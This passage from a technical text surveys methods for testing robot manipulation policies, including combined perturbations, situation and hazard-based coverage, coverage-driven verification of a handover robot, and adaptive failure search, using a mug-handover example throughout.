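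A conventional program often fails when a few conditions together make it run a faulty piece of code, whatever the other conditions are. A learned policy can deteriorate more gradually as conditions move away from its training data. It may tolerate slightly less light, a slightly heavier mug or a hand that arrives slightly late, but fail when all three occur together. The software figures are therefore weak evidence of how many conditions must combine to make a robot fail.

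To find out whether two changes interact, a tester needs to predict the success rate with both changes if they did not interact. Let s₀ be the success rate without either change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present, s₁₂ = s₁s₂/s₀. Suppose the mug robot succeeds in 95% of baseline handovers, 80% with an oily mug and 76% when the person withdraws. The predicted rate with both changes is 0.80 × 0.76/0.95 = 64%. A measured rate of 40% would mean that the combination causes more failures than the two changes would if they acted independently.

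Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs per condition. They measured interaction as a covariance, whose sign depends only on whether the success rate under both changes, s₁₂, is above or below s₁s₂/s₀. Here s₀ is the success rate with no changes, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates with each change alone. The covariance was consistently negative, so pairs of changes reduced success more than the single changes predicted. Testing one change at a time would have made this policy look more robust than it was.

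*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on 20 combinations and found more uneven results. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of episodes on the original tasks, 70.0% when the object had to fit a different opening and 92.5% when an object had a new colour. The formula predicts 69% for those two changes together, but π0.5 succeeded in 12.5%. With a new object colour, a new table texture and different lighting all at once, it still succeeded in 86.7%.

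The drop to 12.5% may be partly due to the tasks rather than the policy. All five policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on this combination, and such similar scores from very different policies could mean that it made most of the tasks close to impossible. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, so a policy that always solved one and never solved the others would score exactly 12.5%. The benchmark's six rounds of human review checked 1,648 task instances, but each instance had only one change, so the review did not cover combinations.

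When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put its load, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 19.8% of episodes, but when the benchmark also displaced one of the robot's joints, it succeeded in 73.8%. An extra disturbance is unlikely to make a task that much easier, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as the timing of the blockage. A tester who combines changes has to recheck that the robot can still complete the task and that each change took effect.

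Some of these results suggest that testing pairs of changes is not always enough. When the destination moved and the robot also lost the object on the way, π0.5 succeeded in 22.9% of episodes. Adding a new object colour, which had little effect by itself, reduced this to 8.3%. In another case, a third change made little difference: π0.5 scored 56.3% when a similar object stood nearby and the target moved, and 56.7% when the benchmark also reworded the instruction.

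### Choosing a few difficult combinations

Some testers look for the most damaging combinations instead of covering all pairs. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines three categories of change by whether they affect the images, the spatial arrangement or the control of the robot. The categories contain 11 factors, 33 attributes and 268 values. Trying every combination would be impossible, so the team used two reference policies, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, to narrow them down.

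They first ran both policies on 18 scenarios with each of the 268 values in turn. They used the results to build seven combinations of categories and then 15 combinations of factors. Of these 15, they excluded any that reduced both policies to zero and kept three, one with a single category, one with two and one with all three. Each had the highest harmonic mean of the two policies' losses for its number of categories, a measure that is high only if both losses are high. They then tested 12 policies on 270 scenarios under each of the three combinations, with 50 episodes per test, for a total of 486,000 episodes.

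The benchmark's robustness score measures how much of its original performance a policy retains, with 100 meaning no loss. The last column of the table roughly estimates how much performance a policy would have to retain under each change if the changes did not interact.

| Categories | Changes combined | Mean robustness score | Retained per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2: robot's starting state, noise in its actions | 16.5 | 41% |
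| 2 | 4: object size, action noise, shifted image, camera height | 8.5 | 54% |
| 3 | 8: including object size, action noise, background and occlusion | 2.9 | 64% |

The fall from 16.5 to 2.9 does not show that changes from different categories interact badly, because the number of changes also doubles at each step. Eight changes that each retain 64% of performance would leave about 3% without any interaction. The changes themselves also differ, since only the first combination varies the robot's starting state. To isolate the effect of adding categories, a tester would have to keep the number and severity of the changes constant. Xiao and colleagues also selected the combinations for how much they reduced performance, so the scores do not describe a typical mixture of conditions.

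Which policy looks best depends on the combination tested. X-VLA had the highest score of all 12 policies under the first combination, 52.4, but scored only 3.5 under the second. Results also depend on the value chosen within a dimension. The two reference policies retained between 13.6% and 89.0% of their performance on average, depending on how far the team displaced the robot's starting state. A tester who tries only one mild displacement can count the dimension as covered without learning much about larger ones.

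Selecting difficult combinations also helped with training. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations with the second combination, which raised its robustness score by 31.8 points on new scenarios with the same combination. Fine-tuning on single changes from LIBERO-Plus raised the score by only 10.9 points, although that dataset had more demonstrations. The first dataset had an advantage in this comparison because it contained the same four kinds of change as the test.

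The low scores point to a difficulty with covering arrays, which need fewer tests because they change many dimensions at once. Each of the 12 mug tests differs from the baseline in at least two dimensions, and tests 8 and 12 differ in all five. If the policy failed every test, the tester would have full pair coverage but would not know which pairs caused the failures. A safer plan for a fragile policy is to run the 11 single-change tests and then the 39 remaining pairs, with everything else at its baseline level. This takes 50 tests, but each failure involves at most two changes.

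## Covering hazardous situations and interactions

A covering array gives every pair of levels the same weight. The 12 mug tests have to include both a damp mug of medium mass and an oily mug with a person who withdraws, although the mug is much more likely to fall in the second case. Safety engineers usually start from the harm instead. They identify the situations that can lead to it, including those that develop between the robot and a person during an episode, and check whether the tests have reached them.

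### Situations that nobody designed for

Alexander and colleagues begin their 2015 report with two imaginary accidents involving delivery robots. One robot leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, expecting to brake on the grass, but snow covers it and the robot slides towards a group of children. The other swerves when it meets an ice-cream van with something like a missile on its roof, and crashes through a garden fence. Three established ways of measuring a test suite could miss both problems.

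*System coverage* is the share of the program's parts that the tests have run. If the software distinguishes only dry, wet and icy weather, a tester can run all of it without trying snow. *Requirements coverage* is the share of the written requirements that the tests have checked. It doesn't reveal that snow is missing if the engineers never wrote a requirement for it, since the tests compare the robot with the same incomplete specification. *Scenario coverage* is the share of a set of predefined scenarios, such as changing lanes or following another car, that the tests have run. Alexander and colleagues expect such sets to be small and each scenario to follow a fixed course, but the robot's trouble with snow begins after it has left its planned course.

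*Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) reviewed the literature up to August 2019 and found 26 papers that used a coverage criterion. Requirements were still the most common basis for coverage, with 12 papers, followed by scenarios with 8 and situations with 6.

To measure *situation coverage*, a tester lists what the robot can meet, such as terrain, weather and other road users, and counts how many of these elements and their combinations the tests include. Alexander and colleagues argue that such tests are less likely to share the programmers' blind spots. For example, a tester who writes each test by hand may assume, as the programmers did, that the ground beside a road is grass. If the tester instead puts snow on a list of surfaces and lets a program combine the list with other conditions, the tests will include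 a snowy roadside even if the tester never thought of one. But someone still has to put snow on the list, and people are unlikely to list very unusual objects.

The situations can be macro or micro. A macro situation is defined by what the test contains, such as a map with trees. A micro situation is something that happens while the robot runs, such as following another vehicle at a fixed distance. For the mug robot, a bystander in the kitchen is a macro situation. A bystander bumping the receiver's arm while the robot and the receiver both hold the mug is a micro situation.

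Testers can produce macro situations by setting up the scene. Micro situations also depend on what the robot does, so Alexander and colleagues suggest searching through many starting conditions until the desired situation occurs. Some setups make the situation nearly certain. For example, if a parked car blocks the robot's lane, the robot will very probably have to overtake it.

### Why the choice of situations needs a theory

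Alexander and colleagues require any criterion that supports a safety argument to have a theory, meaning a reason for treating the cases in a cell as alike. For the mug robot, part of the theory might be that friction determines how hard the gripper has to squeeze. Testers can also check a criterion by experiment. They deliberately put defects, called *seeded faults*, into the robot and see whether tests that satisfy the criterion find them. Such an experiment can expose a weak criterion, but it cannot show that a criterion is good enough for a safety-critical robot.

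In one example, a self-driving car does not allow for the length of a lorry. The two turn at the same moment, and the lorry's rear end swings into the car's path. One of the grid's 60 cells covers a lorry at this shape of junction, but the cell does not specify the directions from which the two vehicles arrive. A tester can therefore fill it with a test in which the lorry comes from a harmless direction.

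Easy encounters also count as much as difficult ones in other cells. A test of a situation has no natural end, unlike a test of a requirement, which ends once the robot has had to meet the requirement and the tester has seen the result. As a partial remedy, Alexander and colleagues suggest filling each cell perhaps ten times, with random variation between runs. They leave open how much confidence a score below 100% deserves. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a less useful test suite. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) found that, with few simulated pedestrians, the pedestrians who caused more near-collisions reached fewer situations, because each test ended at the first near-collision.

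Alexander and colleagues compare situation coverage with MC/DC, a coverage criterion in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome by itself. The researchers call the rationale for trusting MC/DC "extremely flimsy" but accept it as one part of a larger safety effort, and they claim only that situation coverage can play the same role.

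They do not take their situations from a hazard analysis, although they call testing based on safety analysis a "strong rival" because it can reveal requirements that engineers have missed. They object that people do most of this analysis by hand, which becomes difficult when many conditions combine. Later work from the same university uses both approaches. A hazard analysis identifies the dangerous conditions, and a simulator tests combinations of them.

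### From a harm to the levels to test

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Older methods looked mainly for broken components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also looks for accidents in which every component works correctly but the components interact badly, for example because their timing is mismatched.

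*SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) describes four steps in a method for testing robots that share a workspace with people. The analyst lists the harms to avoid, draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets, identifies control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and looks for the causes of those actions.

One harm the mug robot could cause is a scald. Its policy controls the arm and gripper using feedback from a camera and a force sensor, while the person controls their own hand. Opening the gripper is unsafe when the person isn't holding the mug. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to open its fingers after sensing the person's touch. If the person finds the mug hot and lets go within that time, the mug falls, even though the sensor, policy and gripper all worked as designed.

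| Harm | Unsafe action | Conditions that make it likelier | Levels to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scald to the receiver | Gripper opens while the person is not holding the mug | Brief touch, glare that hides the hand | Withdrawal before touching, within 0.3 s of touching, or later; glare from the left or above |
| Scald to the receiver | Gripper holds on while the person pulls | Oily or heavy mug that the robot grips harder | Dry, damp, oily; low, medium, high mass |
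| Scald to a bystander | Arm keeps moving while someone crosses its path | Approach from outside the camera's view | Crossing in view, crossing from behind |

The analysis repeats some dimensions already in the grid, but it also shows that "withdraws" is too coarse a level. It also adds the temperature of the contents, which changes the severity of a drop even if it doesn't change the chance of one. If the tester splits "withdraws" into three levels and adds a dimension for whether the mug contains hot tea, the grid grows from 216 cells to 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 648.

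Some of these cells may be impossible. If "low mass" means an empty mug, it cannot occur with hot tea, and excluding that combination removes 108 cells and leaves 540. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) prunes combinations in the same way, using a table of which conditions exclude each other.

Of the 540 cells, 36 combine hot tea with a withdrawal in the critical 0.3 seconds. A tester with 1,000 episodes could run half of them in those 36 cells, about 14 in each, and spread the rest over the other 504, about one in each. The overall success rate would then no longer estimate how often the robot succeeds in a home, but the tester would know much more about the cells where the robot is most likely to injure someone.

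### An arm that shares its workspace

Lesage and Alexander applied their method to a factory cell where a worker puts small metal parts on a bench and a robot arm carries them to a spot welder and back. A cage normally keeps the worker away from the moving arm. In the simulation, they replaced the cage with a sensor that stops the arm when the worker enters the cell, and they left out the exchange of parts.

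The simulator checked for five events drawn from the hazard analysis. Three were hazards: the arm breaks the speed limit for its region, it breaks the speed limit near another object or person, or there is a collision. The other two were unsafe control actions, in which the arm moves while something obstructs the cell or stops before it reaches its target. The researchers then ran 6,000 simulations, 1,000 for each of six ways of choosing the positions of the arm and worker and whether to restrict the arm's speed.

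All five events occurred with each of the six methods, so event coverage was 100%. This is a strange score to aim for, because a safer arm would score lower. Because the absence of an accident does not show that the tests were thorough, Lesage and Alexander also split each event into its conditions, such as "the arm is too fast" and "something is near the arm". Full coverage requires each condition to be true in some tests and false in others. Each pair of conditions has four true/false combinations, and pair coverage is the share of these combinations, across all pairs, that occurred. Coverage was 75% for single conditions and about 55% for pairs, with very little difference between guided and random selection.

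Full coverage was impossible because some combinations cannot occur. For example, the worker cannot be at the bench and at the welder at the same time. A well-designed robot may also make some combinations impossible. While the mug is in the air, the person is either holding it or not, and the gripper is either open or closed. A robot that never drops the mug cannot reach the combination "not holding, open", so it can cover at most three of these four combinations. A score of 55% is hard to interpret until the tester has determined which of the missing combinations are impossible and which are untested.

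The simulations also exposed gaps in the hazard analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to precede each hazard, but some hazards occurred without one. None of the unsafe actions they listed concerned speed, so none preceded the arm's speed-limit violations. In other runs, the worker collided with an arm that was standing still. The analysis did not cover these collisions because its diagram had no controller for the worker, so the worker's movements did not count as control actions. The simulated worker stayed in one place during each run, so these collisions presumably came from starting positions in which the two already touched, but in a real cell a worker could walk into the arm.

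They also grouped runs by the highest-ranked hazard and unsafe action in each, and reviewed examples from the groups. An event's rank was its number in the hazard analysis. The examples showed that the arm could reach out of its cell and hit the worker, and that it could hit a worker at the bench even when it stayed inside the cell. For the mug robot, a similar review could start with one episode for each way a handover went wrong, so that nobody has to watch all 1,000 episodes.

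### A drone in a mine and a vehicle in a warehouse

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) simulated a drone that surveys an underground mine. Their grid has 2⁵ = 32 situations, from five dimensions with two levels each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether it passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit or completely dark, and whether a person is present. The program picks situations at random, marks them in the grid, simulates the flight and records any violation of two requirements, which are to avoid collisions and to slow down when the drone detects a person within a set distance.

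In complete darkness, the drone followed its route for a short distance and turned a corner using its depth camera, but then hit a bar. The team also seeded three faults. A three-second delay in detecting people stopped the drone from slowing down in time. A false collision signal every 20 seconds made it hit a wall, and a change to how close it had to get to each waypoint also made it crash.

Hazard analysis played a smaller part here than in the factory cell. Proma, Hodge and Alexander chose the faults with guide words from HAZOP, a method in which engineers combine words such as "late" and "more" with parts of a system to think of ways it could go wrong. But they took the five dimensions from a description of the mine's operating conditions, and kept the number small to make the first version manageable. The full description also includes dust, airflow and methane. They explain how to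 calculate a coverage percentage but don't report one. The program also marks a situation as covered before the flight, so turning a corner would count even if the drone crashed at the entrance. A follow-up, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), uses expert rules to give each situation a risk score and tests only those above a threshold.

A grid of this kind keeps the situation fixed for the whole episode, but accidents often begin when one situation changes into another. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, add these transitions to the grid. Their example is a warehouse vehicle whose safety requirements come from a hazard analysis. They define 16 situations by whether the vehicle is passing through a door and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. For each situation, they use tests to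 estimate how likely the vehicle is to stay in it, move to another or fail.

In one illustration, a vehicle with nothing around it has a 3% chance of encountering a person and a 1% chance of failing at each step. Once a person is present, the chance of failure is 7%. A program can combine such figures to calculate the risk from any starting situation. The calculation needs a time limit, because a vehicle that can fail in every situation will eventually fail.

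The paper leaves situations that never occurred during testing out of its final grid, and acknowledges that this may omit rare but dangerous ones. It also makes the grid look complete. If a person and another vehicle never appeared together at a door during testing, the grid would omit that situation instead of showing it as an empty cell to be filled.

### Coverage-driven verification of a handover

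Chip designers have a well-developed procedure for finding and filling gaps in coverage. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied it to a robot that hands an object to a person while they assemble a table together. The robot picks up the object, holds it out, and checks whether the person is looking at it, whether their hand is close, and whether pressure sensors show that they are holding it. It should let go only if all three checks pass. The robot's program is conventional Python code with about 200 statements.

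The procedure uses four components.

- The *test generator* produces a sequence of actions for the simulated person, such as sending a start signal, waiting or looking away.
- The *driver* turns these actions into signals and movements in the simulator, where a floating head and hand represent the person.
- The *checker* watches each run and reports whether the robot met its requirements.
- The *coverage collector* records what the tests have reached.

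The tester looks for coverage gaps and changes the tests to fill them. A gap can also mean that the robot's program has a fault, a requirement is wrong, or the simulator cannot produce the missing event.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues measured statement coverage, the share of the robot's code that ran, and requirements coverage, the share of five requirements whose checks were triggered by a test. They generated 100 tests at random and another 100 that always activated the robot first but were otherwise random. They created four more tests by modeling the handover and using a program to find sequences of actions that would trigger the checks for the first four requirements. The table shows how many tests triggered each check.

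| Requirement | Random (100) | Robot activated first (100) | From the model (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if gaze, pressure and hand position are right | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Do not release it if any of them is wrong | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within a time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Always release, decide not to release, or time out | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Do not close the gripper when the person's hand is too near | 46 | 93 | 4 |

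The robot never failed a check in the 200 random tests, but no test reached a successful handover, so the code for releasing the object never ran. In the tests that activated the robot first, it decided 87 times not to let go. If gaze, pressure and hand position had each been right half the time, independently, the probability of 87 decisions in a row without a release would have been less than 1 in 100,000. The generator must therefore have produced the right combination much less often than one time in eight, because random choices of action do not produce all situations equally often.

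In two of every hundred random tests, the robot started so late that the simulation ended before the fourth check was complete. The model-based tests never produced this case because they followed the intended order of events.

The four model-based tests triggered all five checks, giving 100% requirements coverage, but this measure is coarse. There are seven ways for one or more of gaze, pressure and hand position to be wrong, and only one of the four tests included any of them. Araiza-Illan and colleagues propose also counting combinations of events, which they compare to situation coverage, but they did not record this in the experiment. Their simulation also assumed perfect sensors, so it could not show what happens when glare hides the person's hand. Statement coverage would be even less informative for a learned policy, because a neural network typically runs the same code whatever the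 camera shows.

### Scenario categories and tags on the road

Regulators who approve automated vehicles want test scenarios that cover the operational design domain, and developers often derive these scenarios from recordings of ordinary traffic. De Gelder and colleagues measure whether such a collection is broad enough. They sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in", in which another vehicle changes lanes to get in front of the car. They also give each scenario *tags* for features that matter in the operational design domain, such as "truck" or, in other applications, "rain".

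Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, and let n be the number the tester wants for each combination of tag and category. Tag-based coverage is the average of

min(n, N(L, C))/n

over all tags and categories. Each combination contributes at most 1, so a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortage in another.

Suppose a laboratory has recorded mug handovers in two categories and uses two tags, with these counts:

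| Tag | Person takes the mug | Person withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Oily mug | 40 | 4 |
| Glare | 25 | 0 |

Coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 60% with n = 10 and 75% with n = 1. Another 1,000 recordings of people taking oily mugs would change neither figure, but a single withdrawal in glare would raise coverage with n = 1 to 100%. The formula does not measure whether tags occur together, so a collection can score 100% without any handover that has both an oily mug and glare.

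De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and found more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories. Their 18 tags and 10 categories made 180 combinations. The rarest combination had 12 scenarios, so coverage was 100% at n = 10. By their counts, it would be about 97% at n = 100.

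These scores describe the recorded scenarios, which no automated car had to drive through. Some tag combinations were certain to occur. For example, every scenario in the category "leading vehicle accelerating" has the tags "same lane in front" and "accelerating". The 18 tags describe the type, position, speed and movements of surrounding vehicles but not weather, light or road surface, so full coverage at n = 10 does not mean that the recordings include rain.

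De Gelder and colleagues also measure time-based coverage, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. It was about 75%. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle was near or none was doing anything that fitted the 10 categories. The ego vehicle is the one they treat as the automated car, and they point out that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100%.

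This would require no new recordings. A full score would mean only that every moment fits some category, as it does when all driving is divided into motorway and non-motorway. The 75% score was still useful because it led the analysts to examine the uncategorized moments and decide whether they had missed something important, whereas a score of 100% would leave no such moments to examine.

The new category would also reduce tag-based coverage. It would add 18 combinations, including "no leading vehicle" with the tag "same lane in front", which is impossible. At most 197 of the 198 combinations could then have scenarios, so coverage could not reach 100% unless the analyst removed the impossible one.

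De Gelder and colleagues also measure the share of nearby vehicles that have a main part in some scenario. This share reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. At 15 metres, the scenarios left out some vehicles, such as the second car ahead in a traffic jam, and the share fell substantially when they included neighbouring lanes. In the kitchen, the category "person takes the mug" would cover every moment of a handover even if a child were standing beside the receiver. Counting people instead of moments would show that the child does not appear in any scenario.

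## Searching for conditions in which the robot fails

*Adaptive sampling* means using the results so far to choose the conditions of the next episode. A tester who plans all 1,000 handovers in advance cannot do this. Suppose 50 people have taken a dry mug on cue without a drop, while two people have pulled back from an oily mug and the robot dropped it both times. The tester would learn more by repeating the withdrawal with a lighter mug or in dimmer light than from another dry-mug handover on cue, which would add little.

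Physical trials are slow, and published evaluations usually run fewer than 15 per task, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Failures also tend to cluster, as they did near corners and doorways for Pasch and colleagues' wheeled robot. As a policy improves, evenly spread episodes reveal fewer of its remaining failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the curse of rarity.

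Wei Gao's thesis *Representing Unstructured Environments for Robotic Manipulation* (2021), which includes tests of a mug-handling robot, distinguishes *failure search* from *failure rate estimation*. Failure search looks for conditions in which the robot fails, while failure rate estimation determines how often it fails in use. A developer can retrain the policy on the failures that a search finds, but a customer who wants to know how many mugs will break needs the rate.

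### Running the test farthest from earlier ones

*Adaptive random testing*, which Chen, Leung and Mak introduced for software in 2004, spreads tests out. The tester generates several random candidates, measures the distance from each one to the nearest test already run, and runs the candidate with the largest distance. Suppose the mug robot's tester has already tried handovers in which the person reaches out after 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. For new candidates at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9 seconds, the nearest earlier tests are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1 seconds away, so the tester runs the one at 0.45. With several dimensions, the tester also has to decide how many grams of mass count as much as a tenth of a second.

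The rule makes sense if failures cluster, because a success then makes another success more likely under similar conditions. But it uses only the conditions of earlier tests, not their results. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) added a model that learns from the results which scenes are likely to make the robot fail. They tried two ways of combining this model with distance.

In the first, the program sorts the candidates from farthest to nearest and runs the first one that the model expects to fail. If the model expects none to fail, the program runs the farthest. In the second, the program generates some candidates near earlier failures and runs the one with the highest score

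α × (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance, scaled from 0 to 1).

The weight α is the share of the test budget already used, up to a maximum of 0.85. Suppose one candidate has a 90% predicted chance of failure and a distance of 0.2, and another has a 30% chance and a distance of 0.9. After a quarter of the budget, they score 0.375 and 0.75, so the program runs the more distant candidate. After three quarters, they score 0.725 and 0.45, so it runs the one more likely to fail.

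Kanwal and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models in simulation on picking up one of seven objects. They used each method to choose 200 scenes and repeated this ten times. The table shows the share of scenes in which the robot failed. The last column shows the result of the team's best variant for each model, which makes their method look slightly better than it is because they picked the variant after seeing the results.

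| Policy | Random scenes | Farthest candidate | With failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Distance alone added at most 1.5 percentage points. This is a somewhat unfair test of adaptive random testing. Tests spread evenly over the scenes should fail about as often as random ones, since both land in failing regions roughly in proportion to the size of those regions. Spreading tests out could still find the first failure sooner, but this hardly matters when a third of random scenes fail.

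The predictor found many more failures but few new kinds of failure. For GR00T-N1.6, the number of failures per 200 scenes rose from about 71 to 131. The share of table positions that occurred in failed episodes rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%, and the share of objects with at least one failure from 95.7% to 97.1%. Most of the extra failures therefore involved positions and objects that had already appeared in failures during random testing. A search might add more if there were more objects and failures were rarer.

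### Keeping the worst case found in each region

A search rewarded only for failures may return many versions of the same failure, such as a dropped mug. *Quality-diversity search* avoids this by keeping an archive divided into cells. Suppose the cells combine the three levels of friction with the four levels of timing. The program simulates some handovers, files each one in its cell, and keeps only the one with the highest failure rate in each cell. It then picks a stored case, changes the light or the mug's mass a little, and simulates the result. The new case enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it has a higher failure rate than the case already there.

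The program can use stored cases as starting points for finding other failures. A damp mug that slips when the person is late may not be the worst case overall, but a small change to that case may lead to a serious failure that the program would not reach from an oily mug.

The archive's *filled share* is the fraction of its cells that contain at least one case. If the search has filled 9 of the 12 cells in the mug archive, the filled share is 75%. This measures how much of the chosen space the search has reached. It doesn't measure how often the robot fails, since a filled cell may contain a case in which the robot always succeeded. As in other grids, some empty cells may be impossible to fill. If the program sorts handovers by what happened, such as when the person actually let go, the filled share is a form of realised coverage.

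*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses quality diversity to generate environments for simulated LIBERO tasks. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the scene's object positions, camera, lighting and colours. If a change breaks the task, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate in "pick up the bowl next to the plate", a program makes the smallest correction that restores the task.

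Zhao and colleagues define the cells in their archive by activity in the policy's network rather than by ranges of light or position. They record this activity just before the policy produces its first movement and compress it to two numbers. Two scenes fall in the same cell if the network responds to them similarly at the start, so a new wall colour doesn't count as a new situation if it makes no difference to the policy. But the two numbers retain only about half of the variation in the network's activity, and a tester can't tell from an empty cell which light or camera position is missing.

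The archive has 100 × 100 = 10,000 cells. The search runs each scene four times, so the budget of 3,200 episodes allows at most 800 scenes, enough to fill 8% of the cells. With a 20 × 20 archive, the same 800 scenes could fill every cell. The share of cells filled is therefore meaningful only alongside the size of the archive and the number of scenes tried. Zhao and colleagues compared search methods by the number of useful failures they found and by how different the scenes looked.

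Q-DEG also tends to discard the scenes where the policy fails most often. If all four episodes in a scene fail, the scene gets a score of zero, because the task may have become impossible and there is no successful episode to use for retraining. A policy that fails 90% of the time in a scene will fail all four episodes with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the search will usually discard that scene. This suits a developer who wants training examples, but a safety tester would want to keep such scenes and check whether a person or another robot could complete the task.

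To stop the search from returning to the same cell, each cell has a threshold that starts at zero. Whenever a case's failure rate exceeds the threshold, the threshold rises by a tenth of the difference. The reward is the failure rate minus the threshold, so for a scene with a 75% failure rate it is 0.75 in a new cell and 0.675 the next time. It keeps shrinking until other cells offer higher rewards.

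Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes around the original scenes and with a search that maximised failures alone. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the robot sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded, but Q-DEG's scenes were consistently more varied. The failure-only search found about as many such scenes for the two weaker policies, but fewer for π0.5, the most robust policy. Sampling evenly over the whole range of settings worked badly for the weaker policies because it made most scenes so hard that the robot always failed. For one policy, it found no scenes with mixed results.

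They then set aside a fifth of the Q-DEG scenes for evaluation and retrained π0.5 on its own successes in the rest. The table shows its success rates before and after retraining.

| Evaluation scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| Found by random changes | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| Found by failure-only search | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 38.0% | 81.8% |

The failures were useful for training, although the policy became slightly worse at the original tasks and improved little on the scenes from the failure-only search.

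### Choosing the most informative trial

Some testers want to know how well the robot performs in all conditions, including those where it succeeds. They can fit a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that uses the trials so far to predict the robot's score in untested conditions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After each trial, they update the model and choose the next trial based on how much they expect to learn from it.

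Liao and colleagues tested this on a physical robot arm with three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (three levels) and the camera's position (three levels), which gives 1,089 combinations per task. The arm could reach 804 of these in each of the first two tasks and 723 in the third, where the objects also had to fit beside each other. The team ran all 2,331, at about a minute each, and scored partial progress as well as success.

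One of their surrogate models is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. It treats the scores under conditions x and x′ as related in proportion to

exp(−Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²/ℓᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the dimensions. The model learns a length ℓᵢ for each dimension from the results. If the table's height hardly affects the score, its length becomes large, and a trial at one height tells the tester a lot about the others. This is a graded version of the uniformity hypothesis, since results carry over less and less as conditions become more different.

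Another model is a group of four neural networks trained on the same trials from different random starting values. The tester can choose the next trial by looking for conditions in which the networks disagree. Suppose all four predict a 50% chance that the robot drops a damp mug. For an oily mug, two predict a 100% chance and two predict 0%. The average prediction is 50% for both mugs, but only a trial with the oily mug would show which networks are wrong. That trial would provide one bit of information about the networks, compared with none for the damp mug. Liao and colleagues found that this rule, combined with the group of networks, performed best overall.

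They compared adaptive with random selection using existing results rather than new trials. With each method, they drew 100 results from the complete set, choosing the first 30 at random in the adaptive case, and used the rest to check the predictions. Adaptive selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best average accuracy of random selection. On a measure that also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Both methods used a surrogate model, so the savings came mainly from the choice of trials, although the type of model also differed in some comparisons. Liao and colleagues describe random selection as a strong baseline.

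At a minute per trial, 20 to 40 trials take less than an hour. The replay also left out the work of moving the camera and table whenever the program chose a distant combination, which could reduce the savings in a live test. The savings would matter more if each trial took an hour or broke a mug. They might also be larger with more dimensions, as Liao and colleagues expect, but their experiment had only three.

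In this approach, coverage means how little uncertainty remains across all the conditions. A tester could calculate it as the share of cells in which the model predicts the success rate to within 10 percentage points. If this held for 180 of the mug test's 216 cells after 100 trials, coverage would be 83%, even though the robot had been tested in at most 100 cells.

This kind of coverage depends on the model's assumptions. In Liao and colleagues' tests, changing the camera and table height together reduced scores by about the sum of their separate effects, which is fairly easy to predict from a few trials. A policy that drops the mug only when the mug is oily and the person withdraws would be harder to predict. After successful trials with each condition separately, the model might confidently predict success for both together. Liao and colleagues could check the model's confidence against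 all 2,331 results. A tester without a complete set of results can check it against some randomly chosen trials held back from the model.

### Turning search results into a failure rate

Failures found by search do not show how often the robot will fail. Kanwal and colleagues describe a drop in GR00T-N1.6's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes changed, not the policy.

A tester can correct for the choice of scenes if the search picked them at random with known probabilities. Let p be how often a condition occurs in use and q how often it occurs in the tests. *Importance weighting* multiplies each result by

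w = p/q.

Suppose 1% of the mugs in a home are oily, but the search uses an oily mug in 50 of 200 tests. The robot fails in 10 of these 50 tests and in none of the other 150.

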